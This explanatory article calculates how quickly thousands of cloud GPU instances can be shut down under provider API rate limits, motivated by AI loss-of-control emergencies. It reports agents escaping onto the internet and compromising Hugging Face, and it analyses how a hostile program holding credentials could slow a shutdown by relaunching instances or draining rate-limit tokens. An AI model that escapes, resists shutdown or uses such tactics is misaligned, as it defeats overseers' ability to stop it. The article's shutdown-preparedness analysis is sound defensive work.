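# How fast a cloud provider can terminate thousands of GPU instances at once

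## What a GPU fleet is and what it means to stop one

A GPU fleet is the set of machines that one customer rents from a cloud provider to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A large fleet can hold tens of thousands of machines. The machines contain accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks in bulk. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Amazon and Google also design their own accelerators. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer creates and deletes machines by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API). Switching off a whole large fleet takes many requests, and each one passes through several layers of software and hardware before a chip stops computing.

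### Instances, hosts and accelerators

Cloud providers rent out servers in units called instances. Each instance runs on a host, a physical server in one of the provider's buildings. Usually, software called a hypervisor runs between the instance and the host, letting the provider divide the host among several virtual machines and control each of them from outside. A bare-metal instance has the whole server to itself, with no hypervisor under its operating system, so the provider needs another way to control the server. AWS uses separate hardware for this. It describes its Nitro Cards as devices that control the system independently of the main board, which holds the processors and memory.

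Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs generally come eight to an instance, as in AWS's p5.48xlarge and Google Cloud's a4-highgpu-8g. Instances built on Nvidia's GB200, which joins one CPU to two GPUs, have four GPUs, as in AWS's p6e-gb200.36xlarge and Google Cloud's a4x-highgpu-4g. AWS's trn2.48xlarge has sixteen of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators is therefore 25,000 instances of four, 12,500 of eight or 6,250 of sixteen.

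These ratios matter because a deletion request specifies instances, regardless of how many chips each one has. If a stage of the process handles *r* instances per second, a fleet of *N* instances takes *N*/*r* seconds to pass through it. This is the stage's drain time. At a hypothetical rate of 50 instances per second, the fleet with eight chips per instance takes 250 seconds and the one with four takes 500.

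### Accounts, regions and the two planes

Providers track customers by account, which Azure calls a subscription and Google Cloud calls a project. API rate limits also apply per account. Each instance belongs to a region, a geographic area such as northern Virginia, and to a zone, which is one or more data centers within the region. AWS's *Zonal services* explains that Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the company's machine-rental service, operates and fails independently in each zone.

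A fleet with two accounts in each of three regions needs stop orders sent to six separate places. The orders can run in parallel, which saves time. But whoever sends them needs credentials for both accounts and a complete list of what runs where, because instances in any account missing from the list will keep running.

Cloud engineers also distinguish the control plane from the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the administrative APIs that create, describe, change, delete and list resources, and counts a running instance as part of the data plane. AWS considers control planes statistically more likely to fail because they are more complex. To launch one instance, for example, EC2's control plane has to find a host with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules.

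AWS designs its services so that the data plane keeps working when the control plane fails, a property that AWS's *Static stability* describes in detail. Once launched, an EC2 instance does not need the control-plane API to keep running or to recover from a reboot. Existing resources remain available even when the ability to delete them is impaired. This protects customers such as shops and hospitals from an outage at AWS, but it also means that a GPU fleet keeps computing if the command to stop it cannot get through.

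### Stopping, deallocating and terminating

Stopping an instance shuts it down but lets its owner start it again, while terminating it deletes it. Providers label these states differently. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* uses "terminated" only for an instance that is permanently gone. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instance lifecycle* uses TERMINATED for a stopped instance that the owner can restart, and treats deletion as a separate operation. On Azure, a virtual machine labeled "stopped" still occupies its host, and the customer still pays for it. The customer must deallocate the machine to release the hardware.

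| Provider | Shut down, host kept | Shut down, host given up | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | none | stopped | terminated |
| Azure | stopped | deallocated | deleted |
| Google Cloud | none | TERMINATED | deleted |

At AWS, stopping or terminating an instance erases its memory and any disks inside the host. Stopping preserves the instance's private address and the disks it reaches over the network. By default, termination deletes the disk that holds the operating system. Each of the other network disks has a setting that determines whether it is deleted too, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. Copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can therefore outlast the fleet on a surviving disk or in a separate storage service, and anyone with the right credentials could load them onto new machines.

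Neither the bill nor the reported state of an instance proves that its accelerators are idle, meaning that they are running no customer computation. AWS stops charging for an instance as soon as its state changes to "shutting-down", before the instance has terminated. Google Cloud does not charge for processor time in the STOPPING state, while the operating system is still closing down. Azure's power state is only the last known state of the machine, according to Microsoft. Conversely, if a developer kills a job in software, the accelerators become idle, but AWS still lists the instances as running and charges for them.

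### The size of current fleets

Public figures for AI computing are rarely counts of instances. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses the H100-equivalent, which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one, so a total in H100-equivalents overstates the number of chips in a modern fleet. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has since doubled every seven months, and it projected that Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, would have 1.4 million in 2026.

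Fleet size can also be measured by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 is next with about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site at Abilene with about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

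A developer's whole fleet can be larger than any one site. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI was heading for about 1.44 million GPUs in operation, counting actual chips rather than H100-equivalents. That would be 180,000 machines with eight GPUs each, or 360,000 with four. SpaceXAI owns its hardware, so the figure shows the scale of a frontier developer more than the size of a rented fleet. However, the owner and user of hardware are often different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

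By these standards, 100,000 accelerators is a moderate fleet at the end of 2026, but even a fleet of this size may not be in one place. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers and across regions. An order to stop such a cluster may have to go through several regional control planes.

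### Reasons to stop a fleet at once

Customers delete instances every day to save money, and an hour's delay costs them little. Speed matters in an emergency, such as losing control of an AI system. In a 2025 report for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues describe loss of control as occurring when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They warn that containment may not work if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and they advise developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

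How hard it would be to shut down an AI depends on where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers an AI that has escaped its developer's control and one that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. It describes shutting down such a system as "relatively technically straightforward" if the system is confined to data centers. This is relative to stopping an AI that has spread to personal computers, where the options listed for further research include cutting parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons. Deleting cloud instances is plainly easier than that, but the paper doesn't estimate how long it would take, and a straightforward shutdown could still be slow. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that a company can turn off individual servers,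 but powerful AI systems run across many of them and have no single off switch.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a model's inference (its production of outputs), cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules imposing this requirement within 90 days of enactment, and could order a company to use those means after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended.

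The bill sets no limit in minutes or hours for a shutdown. It requires a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users, and confirm to the department that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The duty to confirm compliance implies a prompt shutdown but doesn't define one. Fines for defying an order, up to $20 million, accrue by the day. The duty to preserve telemetry could slow a shutdown, because termination erases memory and local disks, and a developer whose logs exist only there would have to copy them out first.

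The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing to develop the system cost more than $100 million. It does not name cloud providers. A firm that only rents out the machines would probably not be covered, because it does not operate the model, but a cloud provider that sells access to a frontier model through its own hosted service might be. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), places the duties on "covered developers". An order would therefore normally go to the developer, which would have to send termination requests to its provider under the same API limits as any other customer, unless the provider agreed to step in.

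Other laws leave much the same gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds binding requirements to stop in only seven. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure layer, which could apply directly to a cloud provider.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. The order concerned access, which a developer can cut without deleting any instances.

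### Four points on a clock

Measuring a shutdown requires fixed points, because "the fleet is off" can refer to several different moments. Four are enough for any one instance:

1. Order issued: an authorized person or program tells the shutdown tool to begin.
2. Request accepted: the provider's API accepts the request to terminate that instance. At AWS the instance's state then changes to "shutting-down".
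3. Host acts: the server carrying the instance starts to shut down the operating system, or cuts it off.
4. Accelerator idle: the chips run no more of the customer's computation.

The order is common to the whole fleet, while the other three points differ from one instance to the next. For instance *i*, let *a* be the wait from the order to acceptance, *h* the time from acceptance until the host acts, and *c* the time from then until its accelerators are idle. The time to stop the fleet is that of the slowest instance:

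*T* = max over all *i* of (*a*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

A single stuck machine can greatly increase this figure. If 12,499 instances are idle after a minute and the last one takes an hour, *T* is an hour, even though almost all the computing power was gone after the first minute. Both times are useful because fleets do different work. Losing most of its machines is normally enough to stop a large training run, but a fleet that serves a model to users may keep answering after most of its machines have stopped, since a full copy of the model may fit on a handful of instances.

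Detection and authorization happen before the shutdown is timed, and they can take far longer than the shutdown itself. Axios describes an OpenAI procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior by an agent, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI adopted the procedure after agents it was testing escaped onto the internet in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

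## API rate limits and the time they add

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud limit how often a customer can call their APIs. A request above the limit fails with an error, and the sender has to retry it later. A customer with a few dozen machines rarely notices this, but it can add minutes to shutting down several thousand. The delay occurs after the order is issued and before the provider accepts the request.

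### The token bucket

AWS and Azure enforce their limits with a token bucket, an algorithm that allows a burst of requests and then a steady flow. Each account has a bucket that holds tokens up to a set capacity and gains new ones at a fixed refill rate. Each request uses one token, and a request fails if none remain.

Microsoft illustrates this with a bucket that holds 12 tokens and gains four a minute. If a customer sends 13 requests in one minute, 12 succeed and one fails. Four new tokens arrive for the next minute, so if the customer then sends five requests, one fails. An empty bucket needs three minutes without requests to refill.

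The drain time depends on the same two numbers. Let *B* be the capacity and *r* the refill rate, and suppose that the bucket is full when the order arrives. After *t* seconds the customer has had *B* + *rt* tokens to spend. A fleet of *N* instances that needs one token per instance is through once this total reaches *N*, so:

drain time = max(0, (*N* − *B*)/*r*)

The zero applies to fleets small enough to fit inside the initial burst, which do not wait. For larger fleets, the burst saves *B*/*r* seconds compared with *N*/*r*. If the fleet is many times larger than the bucket, this saving hardly matters and the refill rate determines the time. The saving disappears if other programs in the same account have just used up the tokens.

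### AWS's request and resource limits

AWS has separate buckets for each account in each region. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* sets out two kinds of limit. A request limit counts API calls, and a resource limit counts the instances that those calls affect. The default figures for terminating, stopping and launching instances are:

| API action | Request bucket | Request refill | Resource bucket | Resource refill |
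|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminateInstances | 100 | 5 per second | 1,000 | 20 per second |
| StopInstances | 50 | 5 per second | 1,000 | 20 per second |
| RunInstances (launch) | 5 | 2 per second | 1,000 | 2 per second |

The documentation lists no separate request limit for StopInstances, so the table gives AWS's general limit for actions that change resources. AWS publishes the same limits for its China regions and its European Sovereign Cloud, which suggests they are standard, although it warns that services can vary by region.

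A termination call has to satisfy both limits, and the slower one governs. Which one that is depends on how many instances each call covers, and AWS's *TerminateInstances* allows up to 1,000. With *k* instances per call, a fleet of *N* needs *N*/*k* calls, and the drain time is:

max(0, (*N*/*k* − 100)/5, (*N* − 1,000)/20)

If a shutdown tool sends a separate call for each of 3,000 instances in one account and region, it needs 3,000 request tokens. The bucket supplies 100 at once and the other 2,900 arrive at five a second, which takes 580 seconds. The resource limit alone would allow all 3,000 terminations in 100 seconds. With two instances per call, the wait falls to 280 seconds, and with five it falls to 100. Larger batches don't shorten it further because the resource limit still takes 100 seconds.

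Very large batches can delay some instances. After a first call for 1,000 instances, the resource bucket is empty and takes 50 seconds to collect enough tokens for another call of that size. Three such calls go through at 0, 50 and 100 seconds, so the average instance waits 50 seconds. If the tool instead sends calls of 20 instances, 50 immediately and then one every second, the last instance still waits 100 seconds but the average wait falls to about 34 seconds.

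The operator also chooses which instances to terminate first. It can send termination requests for 1,000 of the 3,000 instances in the first second, for half of them within 25 seconds and for 90 percent within 85. If some machines are running a suspect model and others are only preparing data, the operator can put those running the model in the first 1,000.

Stopping and terminating appear to draw on separate buckets, because AWS applies its limits to individual API actions. A customer could then terminate 1,500 instances while stopping the other 1,500. Each half exceeds its bucket by only 500, so the whole fleet would clear the rate limits in 25 seconds. The customer could terminate the stopped half later.

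After an initial burst of 1,000, AWS limits launches to two instances a second, so launching 3,000 takes 1,000 seconds, ten times as long as terminating them. AWS gives no reason for the difference, though a launch involves more work for the control plane.

This difference helps an operator who is trying to shut down a fleet while a hostile program with the account's credentials keeps launching new machines. If hardware is available and the program launches as fast as the rate limit allows, it can start 1,000 instances at once and two more each second. The operator can terminate 1,000 at once and 20 more each second, so after the initial burst the fleet shrinks by 18 instances a second. Shutting down a fleet that starts at 3,000 instances then takes about 167 seconds, compared with 100 seconds if the program launched nothing.

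A program with permission to call TerminateInstances could make many of the operator's calls fail by calling it continuously, because every call takes a token from the account's request bucket, whoever sends it. Switching to another tool wouldn't help, because AWS applies the same limits to third-party applications, its command-line tool and its web console. The operator would have to revoke the program's permissions first.

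### Azure's two layers of limits

A request to delete an Azure virtual machine passes through two services, each with its own limits. Azure Resource Manager receives management requests for all of Azure and forwards those about virtual machines to Microsoft Compute, the service that runs the machines.

According to Microsoft, requests to delete and deallocate machines through Azure's Microsoft Compute share a bucket of 1,500 tokens per subscription and region, which gains 500 tokens a minute. For 3,000 machines, 1,500 requests succeed immediately and another 500 succeed after each of the next three minutes, so the drain time is three minutes. Azure adds the tokens once a minute instead of once a second, so the formula's result rounds up to a whole minute, and 3,001 machines would take four minutes.

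Powering a machine off without deallocating it uses a different bucket of the same size. An operator could therefore power off 1,500 machines and delete 1,500 others without waiting for Compute's buckets to refill.

Compute also limits requests for each machine, allowing a burst of up to 12 and then four a minute. This prevents requests about a few machines from using up the subscription's allowance. An operator who deletes each machine once won't reach this limit, but a script that retries a failed deletion every second will reach it in about 12 seconds.

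Resource Manager's limit can add more time than Compute's. Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests* describes a bucket of 200 deletions, refilled at ten a second, for each service principal (the identity a program uses to sign in to Azure) in a subscription. A shutdown tool with one identity needs (3,000 − 200)/10 = 280 seconds to delete 3,000 machines, which is longer than Compute's three minutes. If two identities split the work, each needs 130 seconds to send its 1,500 deletions, so Compute's limit is again the slower one.

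Using more identities helps only up to a point, because Resource Manager also limits the whole subscription to 15 times the limit for one identity. The subscription's bucket holds 3,000 deletions and refills at 150 a second. Resource Manager applies the same limits to writes, which change a resource without deleting it, but counts them separately.

The location of the shutdown tool may also matter. Microsoft explains that Resource Manager counts requests in the sender's region, whereas Compute counts them in the machine's region. A tool that runs in one region and deletes 3,000 machines in each of three others would have three Compute buckets but apparently only one Resource Manager bucket per identity. With a single identity, the 9,000 deletions would then take 880 seconds, or almost 15 minutes.

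Microsoft began introducing these Resource Manager limits in 2024. The older scheme allowed each identity 15,000 deletions an hour. The new one refills at ten a second, or 36,000 an hour, which Microsoft describes as a 2.4-fold increase. The change may still make an emergency shutdown slower. A customer could apparently use much of the old hourly allowance in one burst, so 3,000 deletions would have passed Resource Manager without a wait, while the new scheme delays a single identity by 280 seconds. Customers cannot opt out.

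### Google Cloud's minutes and operations in flight

Google Cloud gives each project a fixed allowance of requests per minute. Its *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits* says the allowance renews at the start of each minute on a synchronized clock. A project that uses up its allowance at 10:00:15 has to wait until 10:01:00.

Because the quota resets at the start of each minute, the time needed to send all the delete requests depends on the second at which the shutdown begins. Google Cloud's guide gives no default for the regional write quota, which covers instance deletions, so the customer has to look it up on the project's Quotas page. With a hypothetical quota of 1,000 requests a minute, a tool that starts deleting 3,000 instances at 10:00:15 can send 1,000 requests immediately, 1,000 at 10:01:00 and 1,000 at 10:02:00. The last requests wait 105 seconds. If the tool starts at 10:00:59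 with the full quota still available, they wait 61 seconds.

A separate quota limits how many operations can be in flight, meaning accepted by Google Cloud but not yet completed. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* gives a default of 500 for each type of operation, per project and region. This default applies to stopping an instance, but instances.delete is among a handful of actions with their own defaults. The guide doesn't list the number for deletion, but a customer can find it on the Quotas page or with Google Cloud's command-line tool. Another quota covers all types of regional operation combined, so unrelated work in the project can also count toward it.

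The in-flight quota turns into a rate once the duration of an operation is known. Let *C* be the quota and *d* the number of seconds that one operation takes. Each place in the quota becomes free once every *d* seconds, so *C* places let through:

throughput = *C*/*d* operations per second

For stopping 3,000 instances with the default quota of 500, the first 500 requests go through immediately. Each further group of 500 waits for the previous group to finish. The last group is the sixth, so it waits five times the duration of one operation. The durations below are hypothetical:

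| Duration of one stop operation | Throughput | Wait for the last of 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 16.7 per second | 150 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 8.3 per second | 300 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 4.2 per second | 600 seconds |

The token-bucket formula gives the same answers if *B* is the in-flight quota and *r* is the throughput. AWS and Azure set *r* in advance, while at Google Cloud it depends on how quickly earlier operations finish. If an operation stays in flight while the instance's operating system shuts down, slow shutdowns on some machines delay the requests for others. Stuck operations also reduce throughput, by a fifth if they block 100 of the 500 places.

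The per-minute and in-flight quotas both apply, so the one that allows the lower rate sets the limit. Google Cloud returns error 403 with the reason "rateLimitExceeded" when either is exceeded, so a failed request may not show which one was responsible. The operator needs to know, because the per-minute quota requires waiting for the next minute and the in-flight quota requires waiting for operations to finish. The full API response names the in-flight quota, but Google Cloud omits the name from the project's logs, so a shutdown tool should save the responses it receives. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Compute Engine concurrent operations quota* explains how an operator who has only the logs can compare the API method and location in the log entry with the project's quotas.

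### Comparing the providers for 3,000 instances

The table covers 3,000 instances with eight accelerators each, or 24,000 accelerators in total. It assumes that all the instances are in one account and region, that the default limits apply, and that the rate-limit buckets are full at the start. The times are measured from the order to terminate until the provider has accepted the termination requests for half the instances, and until it has accepted them for all.

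| Method | Limit that governs the total | Half the fleet | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, ten instances per call | Resource limit | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| AWS, one instance per call | Request limit | 280 seconds | 580 seconds |
| Azure, two identities | Microsoft Compute | 55 seconds | about 180 seconds |
| Azure, one identity | Azure Resource Manager | 130 seconds | 280 seconds |
| Google Cloud, stopping, if each operation takes 60 seconds | Operations in flight | 120 seconds | 300 seconds |

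The time added by rate limits depends more on how the customer writes the shutdown tool than on the choice of provider. Batching makes the AWS shutdown almost six times as fast, and using a second identity saves more than a minute and a half on Azure. The Google Cloud figure is less certain than the others because it is based on an assumed duration and applies to stopping instances. The limit for deleting them could be higher or lower.

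These times apply only if the tool uses each token as soon as it arrives. A tool that waits longer than necessary after an error will take more time, and one that retries too early will use up tokens on calls that fail.

### Why the limits exist

The limits protect a control plane that many customers share. AWS says they are meant to maintain EC2's performance and ensure fair use, and Microsoft gives similar reasons for Azure. In its general advice on designing online services, AWS recommends building a service to handle a known number of requests, which load testing can establish, and rejecting any requests above that number with an error that lets the sender try again later. AWS suggests using a token bucket to do this.

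Without rate limits, one customer's faulty script could slow down the API for everyone in the region, including another customer with an urgent shutdown. The limits protect customers much less from their own mistakes. At AWS, a faulty script can terminate 1,000 of the wrong machines in the first second.

Per-account limits also don't guarantee that the region can handle requests from every account at once. If 20 customers each sent a full burst to AWS, the limits would allow 20,000 terminations in a second, but the control plane might not have the capacity to process them promptly.

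### Raising the limits before an emergency

Customers can ask for higher limits. At AWS, they open a support case and state the region, the API action and the new bucket capacity or refill rate. AWS also asks them to say whether they mean the request limit or the resource limit, since TerminateInstances has both. It advises asking for at most three times the existing limit at a time. A customer who follows this advice needs two requests to go from 20 terminations a second to 180, the first for 60.

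AWS also recommends raising the refill rate before the capacity. That suits customers who send many requests all day, but a fleet shutdown happens once and starts with a full bucket, so capacity matters more for smaller fleets. If AWS triples the resource refill rate to 60 a second, terminating 3,000 instances takes 33 seconds. If it triples the capacity to 3,000 instead, all the requests can go through at once, provided each call covers at least 30 instances so that the request bucket doesn't run out. A fleet of 4,000 takes 50 seconds with either change, and larger fleets finish sooner with the higher refill rate.

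AWS's template for the support case asks for the one-hour period when usage or throttling peaked and, if available, the IDs of some requests that exceeded the limit. A customer who is preparing to shut down a whole fleet but has never done so has no such records. A drill could produce them using a few thousand of the cheapest virtual machines instead of GPUs, because the resource limit counts instances regardless of their size.

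Usage alerts are unlikely to warn a developer in advance that an API limit is too low for terminating the whole fleet. AWS (2025) introduced a feature that notifies customers before they run out of a quota, and customers can also set an alarm for when they approach an API limit. But terminating a few machines on a normal day uses almost none of the allowance, so it wouldn't trigger either alert. The developer has to calculate the drain time from the fleet's size and recalculate it as the fleet grows.

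Google Cloud customers can request a higher quota through the web console, but system limits are fixed. One system limit covers all read and write requests that a project makes in a region, so even after an increase in the write quota, deletions still count toward the same limit as other requests, such as status queries.

Getting a limit increase can take far longer than the shutdown it is meant to speed up. *Runtime卷出新高度，亚马逊云科技悄悄把Agent的“跑道”拓宽了5倍* (李, 2026) quotes Amit Chandak, chief analytics officer of the IT consultancy Kanerika, as saying that companies have to submit a support ticket with a business reason and may wait days or weeks. Chandak was talking about another AWS service, which runs AI agents, and an emergency request might well move faster. Even so, a higher resource limit would save a customer with 3,000 AWS instances at most 100 seconds, and opening the support case could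 easily take longer than that, so an increase is useful only if it is already in place when the shutdown order comes.

Customers can also increase their total API capacity by splitting the fleet among accounts, since each account has its own limits. Google Cloud confirms that one project's usage does not reduce another's quota. On AWS, 3,000 instances in three accounts of 1,000 each fit within the three resource buckets, and the drain time falls to zero if the tool uses batches of at least ten. Splitting the fleet requires no approval for higher rate limits, but the shutdown tool needs working credentials for all three accounts.

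## Batch operations and what makes them fail

Each provider has calls that stop or delete many instances at once, so terminating a fleet of 3,000 may take only a handful of calls. The customer either lists the instances or acts on the managed group that contains them, which the provider keeps at a chosen size by replacing any instances that disappear. AWS calls this an Auto Scaling group, Azure a virtual machine scale set and Google Cloud a managed instance group. Batching saves time, but a single wrong entry can make a whole call fail, and a managed group may replace instances while an operator is still deleting them.

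### How many machines one call can cover

| Call | What it covers | Most machines per call |
|---|---|---|
| AWS TerminateInstances | Listed instances | 1,000 |
| AWS DeleteFleets, for "instant" fleets | Everything the fleet request launched | 1,000 |
| AWS DeleteAutoScalingGroup, forced | One group | The whole group |
| Azure scale-set delete or deallocate | One scale set | 1,000, or 600 with custom images |
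| Azure Scheduled Actions (cannot delete) | Listed machines | 100 |
| Google Cloud deleteInstances | Listed members of one group | 1,000 |
| Google Cloud resize to zero | One group | 1,000 by default in a single zone, 2,000 with a different setting |

AWS's *terminate-instances*, the manual for the command-line version of TerminateInstances, recommends batches smaller than the maximum. AWS won't delete an Auto Scaling group that still has instances in it unless the request uses the forced option.

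The limit of 600 machines per Azure scale set, given in Microsoft's *FAQ for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets*, applies to machines that start from the customer's own disk image. GPU machines often do, because they need particular drivers. A fleet of 3,000 such machines would need at least five scale sets. Microsoft's *Virtual Machine Scale Sets* explains that a deallocation call takes a list of machines but covers the whole scale set if the caller leaves the list out. This is convenient in an emergency, but a script that omits the list by mistake will shut down every machine in the set.

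Azure's ordinary delete call covers one machine. *Announcing General Availability of Scheduled Actions for Azure Virtual Machines* (TravisCragg_MSFT, 2025) describes a service that can stop, start and hibernate machines outside a scale set, but not delete them. It accepts up to 100 machines per call and 5,000 per action. In the example, a fictional company hibernates 3,000 machines with 30 calls and allows 15 minutes for it. The service doesn't raise the subscription's limits, but it sends requests as fast as they permit and retries temporary failures, so the customer doesn't have to write that code.

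According to Microsoft's *@azure/arm-computebulkactions package*, a newer Azure interface can delete or deallocate machines in bulk, check progress and cancel operations, and it returns a separate error for each machine that fails. Microsoft labels one version of the software a public preview and warns of incompatible changes, so a developer who builds a shutdown tool on it should retest the tool after each update.

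On Google Cloud, an operator can shrink an instance group to zero or list the machines to delete. The list is better if some machines are more urgent to delete than others, because a shrinking group deletes its machines in an arbitrary order, according to the API description in Hackage's *Gogol.Compute.InstanceGroupManagers.Resize*.

### How batches count against rate limits

At AWS, the resource limit counts every instance in a batch. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* says that most Azure requests count once toward a limit but that a batch request, such as one that resizes a scale set, can count several times. Azure returns the number of times a request counted in the x-ms-request-charge response header.

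Microsoft's sample response to the deletion of one scale set lists four remaining allowances: 107 and 587 for scale-set deletions, 3,704 for batched machine requests, and 4,720 for queued machine operations. Deleting a large scale set therefore probably uses an allowance for every machine in it, as well as one for the request. A developer can check this by deleting a small scale set in a drill and reading the response headers.

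Microsoft's limit on deleting whole scale sets is unlikely to matter. Removing 3,000 machines may take only five scale-set deletions, and Microsoft allows a burst of 525 per subscription and region, then 175 a minute.

Google Cloud marks a group deletion as DONE once the request succeeds, so accelerators may still be running at that point. Google cautions that the underlying deletions take additional time and that the customer has to check them separately. If the group serves users through a load balancer, Google Cloud may first let open connections finish. Removing a machine can then take up to 60 seconds longer than the period the customer has set for those connections to finish.

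### When one entry blocks the others

If one instance ID in a TerminateInstances call is wrong, AWS terminates none of the listed instances, so an error in a batch of 1,000 can leave the other 999 running.

An invalid ID is more likely to come from an outdated list than from a typing mistake. AWS keeps a terminated instance visible for about an hour, and a second request to terminate it during that time succeeds without doing anything. After that, the ID presumably becomes invalid, so a list made two hours before the emergency could contain IDs that make whole calls fail.

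EC2's error message normally includes the invalid ID, so the tool can remove it and try again. If the tool can't read the message, it can split the batch in half, send both halves, and repeat with the half that fails. With one wrong ID among 1,000, the first split terminates 500 instances, and ten rounds of two calls isolate the wrong ID. Those 20 calls use as many request tokens as EC2 refills in four seconds at the default rate.

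Google Cloud's managed groups are stricter about repeated requests. By default, a deletion fails for every listed machine if one of them is not in the group or is already being deleted. In Google Cloud's example, only one of four listed machines is still in the group, so the default command returns FAIL for all four and deletes nothing. With `--skip-instances-on-validation-error`, the same command deletes the remaining member and marks the other three SKIPPED, with a reason for each. A shutdown tool should always use this option, because an autoscaler or another operator may already be deleting some of the same machines. Even with this option, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instance-groups managed delete-instances*, the whole call fails if a name is badly formatted or a machine is in the wrong zone or region.

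A machine marked SKIPPED may still be running. In the example, one skipped machine had left its group through the "abandon" command, which removes a machine from the group but leaves it running. The tool has to delete an abandoned machine with a separate call.

A group can also contain queued machines that do not exist yet. The tool has to delete these by name because they have no API URL. Google Cloud's *InstanceGroupManagersDeleteInstancesRequest* does not allow names and URLs in the same request, so deleting the whole group may take two requests.

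On Azure, a scale-set call can return "202 Accepted" before any machine has stopped, and the operation may later fail on individual machines. Microsoft offers an optional setting, resilient delete, that retries a failed deletion up to five times. During the retries, the machine's state alternates between Deleting and Failed, so a tool that treats Failed as final may stop too early. The separate ResilientVMDeletionStatus property shows whether Azure is still retrying.

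A rate-limit error can also end a shutdown early if the tool doesn't handle it. Accops' *Azure Rate Limiting (AzureRL)* describes this failure in the company's product HyWorks. During large teardowns, HyWorks sent calls faster than Azure accepted them and did not retry the rejected ones, so the operation failed and someone had to rerun it by hand. Accops has since added retries and a limit on simultaneous calls. Azure's error response identifies the limit that the caller exceeded and includes a Retry-After header with the minimum wait in seconds.

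### Termination protection and locks

Customers can protect important machines from accidental deletion, but the same protection gets in the way of an emergency shutdown.

At AWS, one instance with termination protection blocks the termination of every other instance in the same call and zone. A call that covers several zones can therefore partly succeed. In the manual's example, a call lists two instances in us-east-1a and two in us-east-1b, and one of the instances in us-east-1b is protected. AWS terminates both instances in us-east-1a and neither in us-east-1b, and reports the request as failed. A tool that checks only the error would wrongly list all four as still running.

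Smaller batches reduce the damage. Suppose that 1 percent of instances have protection, scattered at random, and that each call covers *k* instances in one zone. An unprotected instance terminates at the first attempt only if the other *k* − 1 are also unprotected:

probability = 0.99^(*k* − 1)

The chance of success is 96 percent for calls of five instances, 83 percent for calls of 20, 37 percent for calls of 100 and close to zero for calls of 1,000. Calls of five can already terminate 3,000 instances in 100 seconds, the shortest time AWS allows, so larger calls add risk without saving time.

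AWS's documented command for removing termination protection takes one instance at a time. If it falls under AWS's general limit for actions that change resources, removing protection from 3,000 instances would take almost ten minutes, far longer than terminating them. Termination protection does not block stopping, which has its own protection setting, so an operator in a hurry can stop the protected instances first and terminate them later.

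Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion* describes a similar setting, which is off by default and does not work for members of managed groups. Only someone with permission to create instances can turn it off. An operator who starts a shutdown by withdrawing that permission from everyone therefore can no longer delete the protected machines.

Azure locks can prevent machines from being deleted. The manual for Cloud Custodian, a tool that enforces rules on cloud accounts, lists two types, CanNotDelete and ReadOnly, in *Azure Common Actions*. An operator can still power off or deallocate a machine with a CanNotDelete lock, but not one with a ReadOnly lock. A lock on a subscription applies to everything in it, so one forgotten lock can block the deletion of every machine in that subscription.

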